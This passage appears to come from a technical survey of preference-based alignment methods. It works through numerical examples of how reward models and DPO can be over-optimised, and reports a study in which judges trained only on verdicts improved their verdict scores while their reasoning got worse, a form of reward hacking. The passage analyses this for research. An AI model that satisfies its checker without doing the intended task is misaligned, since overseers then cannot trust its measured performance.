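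The outer loss can itself be a poor measure of response quality. Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and annotators always prefer the first. A policy that always gave the first response would produce only identical pairs, which would be labelled at random, so the loss would be 0.69. With a KL coefficient of 1, the loss is lowest, at 0.54, when the reward model scores the first response about 1.2 points higher. The resulting policy still gives the worse response 23 per cent of the time. Without the KL penalty or a bonus for randomness, the policy always gives the higher-scoring response, so the loss is 0.69 whichever response that is. Ordinary reward-model training on a fixed set of comparisons would keep raising the better response's score relative to the other's.

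Other nested methods use a different outer objective. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) searches for a way to spread the reward over a response, comparing candidates by the trained policy's average reward on validation prompts. This measures the policy directly, but errors in the validation reward can still skew the search. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) replaces preference labels with example responses. It alternates between improving the policy and fitting the reward model to the examples, so the result depends on how well those examples represent what users want.

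### Removing the separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward function, which the developer can calculate from the policy's own probabilities. The term $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for two responses to the same prompt. It cancels when this expression replaces the scores in the reward model's training loss:

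$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

Minimising this loss on the preference data removes the mismatch between the reward model and the policy, because a single model now serves as both. The labels may still differ from what users want, and a lower loss may not improve the final evaluation.

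The merged objective also has gaps, because DPO's loss depends only on how the odds between the chosen and rejected responses have changed since training began. Suppose the reference policy produces the chosen response 0.1 per cent of the time and the rejected one 10 per cent, with β = 0.1. If training doubles the first probability and halves the second, the implied rewards rank the pair correctly, but the policy still produces the rejected response 25 times as often. The chosen response becomes more likely than the rejected one only once the loss falls below 0.49, from 0.69 at the start of training. Ranking accuracy based on these implied rewards can therefore be high even when the policy rarely produces the responses that annotators preferred.

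The loss also ignores responses that appear in no comparison. In the earlier three-response example, the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. Suppose annotators compared only A and B. These two policies have the same DPO loss, because their odds of A against B are the same:

| Policy | A | B | C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
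| Stays near the reference on C | 88.3% | 11.7% | 0.03% | 0.88 |
| Moves most probability to C | 8.8% | 1.2% | 90% | −0.81 |

In RLHF with β = 0.5, the second policy would incur a KL penalty of 1.9 points, compared with 0.2 for the first, so RLHF would prefer the second only if the reward model heavily overrated C. DPO's derivation includes the same penalty, but the comparisons do not enforce it for C. In practice, C's probability depends on how the network generalises.

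Long training can make this worse. If every label for a pair favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as the odds of that response over the other grow, and there is no limit to how far they can grow. At β = 0.1, reaching a loss of 0.05 multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by about 8 trillion. An equally overfitted reward model would have the same extreme optimum, but a reinforcement learning run may stop well before reaching it.

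The 2024 study of scaling laws for direct alignment algorithms had already found that quality rises and then falls during DPO-type training. The OCRM researchers also found that DPO did worse on summaries with longer training, so they reported its results after 100,000 samples, a third of the number they used for PPO. DPO and standard reinforcement learning each did better in three of the six settings they compared. In a separate single-seed test, DPO did better when preference data were scarce, and reinforcement learning did better when they were plentiful.

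Correcting the data has not helped DPO much. WPO, a DPO variant that weights each comparison by its probability under the current policy, changed win rates by at most about 3 points in either direction. The OCRM paper argues that these weights are correct only if the original policy produced all responses equally often. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses the same kind of importance weights in DPO-type training as OCRM uses for reward models.

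DPO can also train on new responses from the current policy. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) derives this version by substituting the closed-form optimum into the bi-level problem, which gives a single DPO-type loss. As in the original problem, the policy affects the loss both by how it ranks responses and by which responses it generates. In the two-response example, the loss is therefore again lowest when the policy gives the worse response 23 per cent of the time. New samples solve the problem of outdated data, but the policy can still lower the loss by generating responses whose comparisons are easy to predict.

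### Replacing learned rewards with automatic checks

For some tasks, such as mathematics and coding, a program can supply the reward. This leaves no preference model to exploit, but training still optimises only what the program checks.

Lai and colleagues trained judges on verdicts alone, although they wanted correct verdicts for sound reasons. The automatic check was whether the judge picked the response with the correct label. The researchers measured both the verdicts and the reasons before and after training the 14B judge, using Gemini-3-Pro to compare its reasons with the reference explanations.

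| Test | Right verdict, before | Right verdict, after | Right verdict and reasons, before | Right verdict and reasons, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 75.5% | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| PPE Preference | 65.2% | 65.7% | 41.1% | 35.6% |

After training, the 14B judge was slightly better on all three tests at what the program checked, but worse at what the researchers wanted. The 8B judge's results were less consistent, and it improved on both measures on RewardBench 2. The 14B judge's decline did little visible harm to the policy, whose average score was 59.4 with the trained judge and 59.1 with the untrained one.

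The example also shows why adding more checks may not be enough. R-Align reversed the decline by checking the reasons too, and the 14B judge's share of right verdicts with matching reasons on HelpSteer3 rose to 54.0 per cent. But a program can't compare reasons by a fixed rule, so the reward again depended on a language model's judgement. Lai and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B's decisions about matching reasons with Gemini-3-Pro's, and its F1 score, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100, was between 84 and 91. Further training could exploit the cases that GPT-OSS-120B gets wrong.
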